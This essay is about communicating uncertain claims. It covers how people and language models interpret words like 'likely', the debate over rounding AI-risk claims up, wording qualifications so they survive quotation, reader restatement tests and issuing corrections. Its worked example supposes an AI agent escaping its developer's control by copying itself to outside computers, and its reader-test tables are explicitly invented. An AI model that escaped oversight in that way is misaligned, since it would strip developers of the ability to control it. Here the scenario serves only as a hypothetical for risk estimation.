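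The finding itself then lost a qualification in a headline. Fortune published an article by one of the researchers, Kejriwal (2026), *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, and the headline continued, "They mean 80% when they say 'likely' but humans hear 65%". "They" refers to chatbots in general, but the 80% came from GPT-4, and the older GPT-3.5 was closer to people.

Newer models seem closer too. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compared 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with pooled results from 20 studies of people. The models' average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, and people's add up to 85%, so the models were on average about 5 points higher per word. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at 51% and people at 37%. Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number,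 asked for a matching phrase, and then asked what number the phrase stood for. Most models were reasonably consistent, but a few did no better than chance. If one model turns a number into a word, another model may therefore read that word as a different number.

### Whether to choose which way to be rounded

Some readers turn any probability into yes or no, as Konold's students did. People in AI safety disagree about how an author should respond, often using the arrival of AGI as their example. Some hold that the public will hear "there's a good chance AGI is near" as either "AGI is near" or "AGI is not near", so the author should pick whichever does less harm if it is wrong. They would pick "near", because preparing too early loses some money and reputation, while preparing too late could be disastrous. They also think that a message to thousands of people can carry only about five words,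 so if the author insists on a paragraph, someone else will choose the five.

Others reply that officials and scientists, who matter most, can tell "a good chance" from "yes" and will find "yes" overconfident. A false claim of "near" may also lead people to stop saving for retirement and researchers to abandon slow but valuable projects, and advocates lose credibility when nothing happens. Their colleagues can no longer tell whether they believe "near" or are using it as a slogan.

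Nate Soares, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), argues that people should say what they believe, though he worries mainly about those who understate their fears. He thinks politicians saw SB 1047, a Californian AI bill that the governor vetoed, as ordinary regulation of a normal industry. The bill required little more than annual safety reports, which is a strange request from people who expect extinction. If he is right, readers also simplify a timid message, taking it to mean that there is no great danger.

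Soares's main evidence is the response to his book. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and one of the bill's drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a milder bill might have passed. Praise from people who were sent a book is also weak evidence of how the public reads one sentence. In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected to treating beliefs as obvious when the audience doesn't find them obvious. The reply was that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't.

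A very blunt sentence can be an honest statement of belief. *The title is reasonable* defends the claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as probably true, though with less confidence than Yudkowsky and Soares have. The book's title is honest for people who believe it, but someone who put the chance at 10% would overstate their view by using it.

If missing a disaster would be much worse than raising a false alarm, that can justify acting on a 10% risk, but it does not require telling anyone that the disaster will happen. Rounding the risk up to a certainty may not attract more attention either, since exaggerated press releases got no clear advantage. Defenders of rounding up are right that someone will shorten the message, so the author should write the short version first, for example "10% risk AI kills everyone".

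Climate scientists had a similar argument decades ago. In a 1989 interview, Stephen Schneider of Stanford described a "double ethical bind" in which scientists must include every doubt, but to win public support they need media coverage, which rewards scary scenarios and simple statements. He said each scientist had to balance being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics who quoted the passage for years as a defence of exaggeration usually left out that last sentence.

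### Writing a sentence that survives quotation

Schneider put his most important qualification at the end, in a sentence of its own, where it was easy to cut. An author can prevent this by making the qualification part of the claim's grammar:

| Easy to cut | What a careless quotation leaves | Harder to cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "If banks drop human review, there is a 50% chance of a $100 million theft by the end of 2029." | "There is a 50% chance of a $100 million theft" | "Dropping human review would raise the chance of a $100 million theft by the end of 2029 from 1% to 50%." |
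| "An AI agent could steal $100 million by the end of 2029. We put the chance at 11%." | "An AI agent could steal $100 million" | "There is an 11% chance that an AI agent will steal $100 million by the end of 2029, and an 89% chance that none will." |
| "Losses could exceed $300 million," with a footnote: "In 5% of our simulations." | "Losses could exceed $300 million" | "Losses exceeded $300 million in 5% of our simulations, and the median was $40 million." |

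In the first row, the condition has become the subject of the sentence, so removing it from a quotation leaves an incomplete sentence. "Would raise" also implies that human review causes the difference. An author who isn't sure of that can write, "The chance is 50% without human review and 1% with it."

To check a draft, the author can read each sentence that mentions a disaster or a number as if it were the only one a newspaper printed. Any that the author would not stand by on its own needs rewriting. Other sentences can be left alone, because a text with every qualification in every sentence would be unreadable. The abstract and press release need the same check, and the author should give the press office a headline.

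### How to run a restatement test

The readers should belong to the intended audience and should not have discussed the text with the author. Colleagues are poor test readers, because they already know what the author thinks and will fill in missing qualifications from memory. Half the readers can see the full text and half only the headline and first paragraph. They then answer these questions, in order:

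1. In a sentence or two, what does the author claim?
2. What chance does the author give the outcome overall? (Readers may answer "the text doesn't say".)
3. What chance does the author give it if the condition holds, and if it does not?
4. What would count as evidence that the author was wrong?
5. What chance would you give it yourself?

The open question comes first because the third question reveals that there is a condition. The last question helps distinguish readers who disagree from readers who misread. The author should write down the acceptable answers before seeing any replies.

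Five to ten readers are enough to find the worst problems. If 30% of the audience would misread a sentence, the chance that at least one of five readers does so is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, and with ten readers it is 97%. But such a small test cannot show that a text is safe from misreading. If none of ten readers makes a mistake, the result is still compatible with a misreading rate of 26%, by the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule.

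Comparing two wordings takes more readers. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, an author needs about 30 readers per wording to detect a drop in errors from 36% to 6%, as in Savelli and Joslyn's work, and about 300 per wording to detect a drop from 30% to 20%.

In *Extrapolating from Five Words*, Worley (2023) suggests using language models to find out what people would infer from a very short message. This is inexpensive, and Petridis and colleagues' results suggest that models interpret most probability words roughly as people do. But a model's answers may not show what people miss when they skim. Models are more useful for checking how models themselves summarize a claim. An author can ask several current models for a one-sentence summary, ten times each, and count how many summaries keep the condition and the number.

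### A claim before and after testing

In this invented example, the authors think there is a 25% chance that a leading AI developer will stop having people review what its agents do. If that happens, they see a 40% chance that by the end of 2030 an agent will copy itself to outside computers and run there for a week. If it doesn't, the chance is 4%. The overall chance is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 13%. Their first draft reads:

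We expect human review to continue, in which case the probability that AI agents escape their developers' control by the end of 2030 is 4%. If review ends, the probability is 40%.

One of ten invented readers writes, "They think it's nearly fifty-fifty that AI gets loose by 2030." This reader has lost the condition. Another writes, "40% if companies stop checking, but I'd say 1%, because someone would pull the plug." This is disagreement, so it is no reason to change the wording. The authors revise the draft:

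> We think there is a 13% chance that an AI agent will escape its developer's control by the end of 2030, meaning that it copies itself to outside computers and runs there for a week. We expect developers to keep human review, but ending it would raise the chance of an escape from 4% to 40%. If review ends soon and no agent escapes by the end of 2030, that will count against our 40% estimate.

They test it on ten new readers. All the results in the table are invented:

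| Question | Acceptable answer | Correct, first draft | Common mistake | Correct, revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall chance | First draft: "the text doesn't say"; revision: 13% | 2 of 10 | "40%" | 8 of 10 |
| Chance if review ends | 40% | 9 of 10 | "Almost certain" | 10 of 10 |
| Chance if review continues | 4% | 3 of 10 | "Zero" | 9 of 10 |
| Evidence against the 40% | Review ends and no agent escapes | 1 of 10 | "No escape by 2031" | 7 of 10 |

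Two readers of the revision still give 40% as the overall chance. If the text is for people who have no say over human review, the writers could move the 40% to a later paragraph and test again. They suggest the headline "AI escape risk is 13%, or 40% without human review".

### Correcting a misreading

Corrections often fail to reach the people who saw the mistake, and they don't convince everyone who reads them. In March 1996 APS News, a publication of the American Physical Society, printed an article by Julian Simon that falsely quoted Schneider as saying scientists should consider "stretching the truth". APS News gave Schneider space to reply, and he reproduced the whole passage from his interview, marking what Simon had quoted and what Simon had added. Cut versions were still circulating in 2005, when Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* printed the full text. The first reader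 to comment saw no substantial difference between the two.

Psychologists have found that a correction usually weakens a false belief, but that people often keep using the false information in their reasoning. Corrections tend to work better when they supply an explanation to replace the mistake. These findings come mostly from experiments on simple facts, such as the cause of a fire, and may not apply to misread probabilities.

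Correcting press release writers may do more good than correcting their readers. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of releases about correlational studies overstated cause and effect in 2014. In 2015, after Sumner and colleagues had published their findings, 13% did. The samples were small, though, and the fall may have had other causes. Exaggeration in the news did not clearly decline.

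An author who finds a misreading should first correct the original page, since later reporters and language models may draw on it. The author should add a dated note at the top, beside the claim, and make the same change to any abstract or press release that omits the qualification. The author should also post the correction wherever the mistake is spreading, and send the reporter and the publication's corrections desk a replacement sentence they can paste in. This may not work, since the AI 2027 team got only one reply.

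The correction should open with the right number, because some people will read no further. It should then explain where the wrong number came from, say whether the estimate has changed, and admit any fault in the original wording. If a newspaper had reported the 40% from the first draft above, the authors could write:

> We put the chance that an AI agent will escape by the end of 2030 at 13%. Some reports gave 40%, which is our estimate if human review ends. We have not changed either estimate. Our first version left out the 13% and put our expectation that review will continue in a footnote. Both now appear in the opening paragraph.
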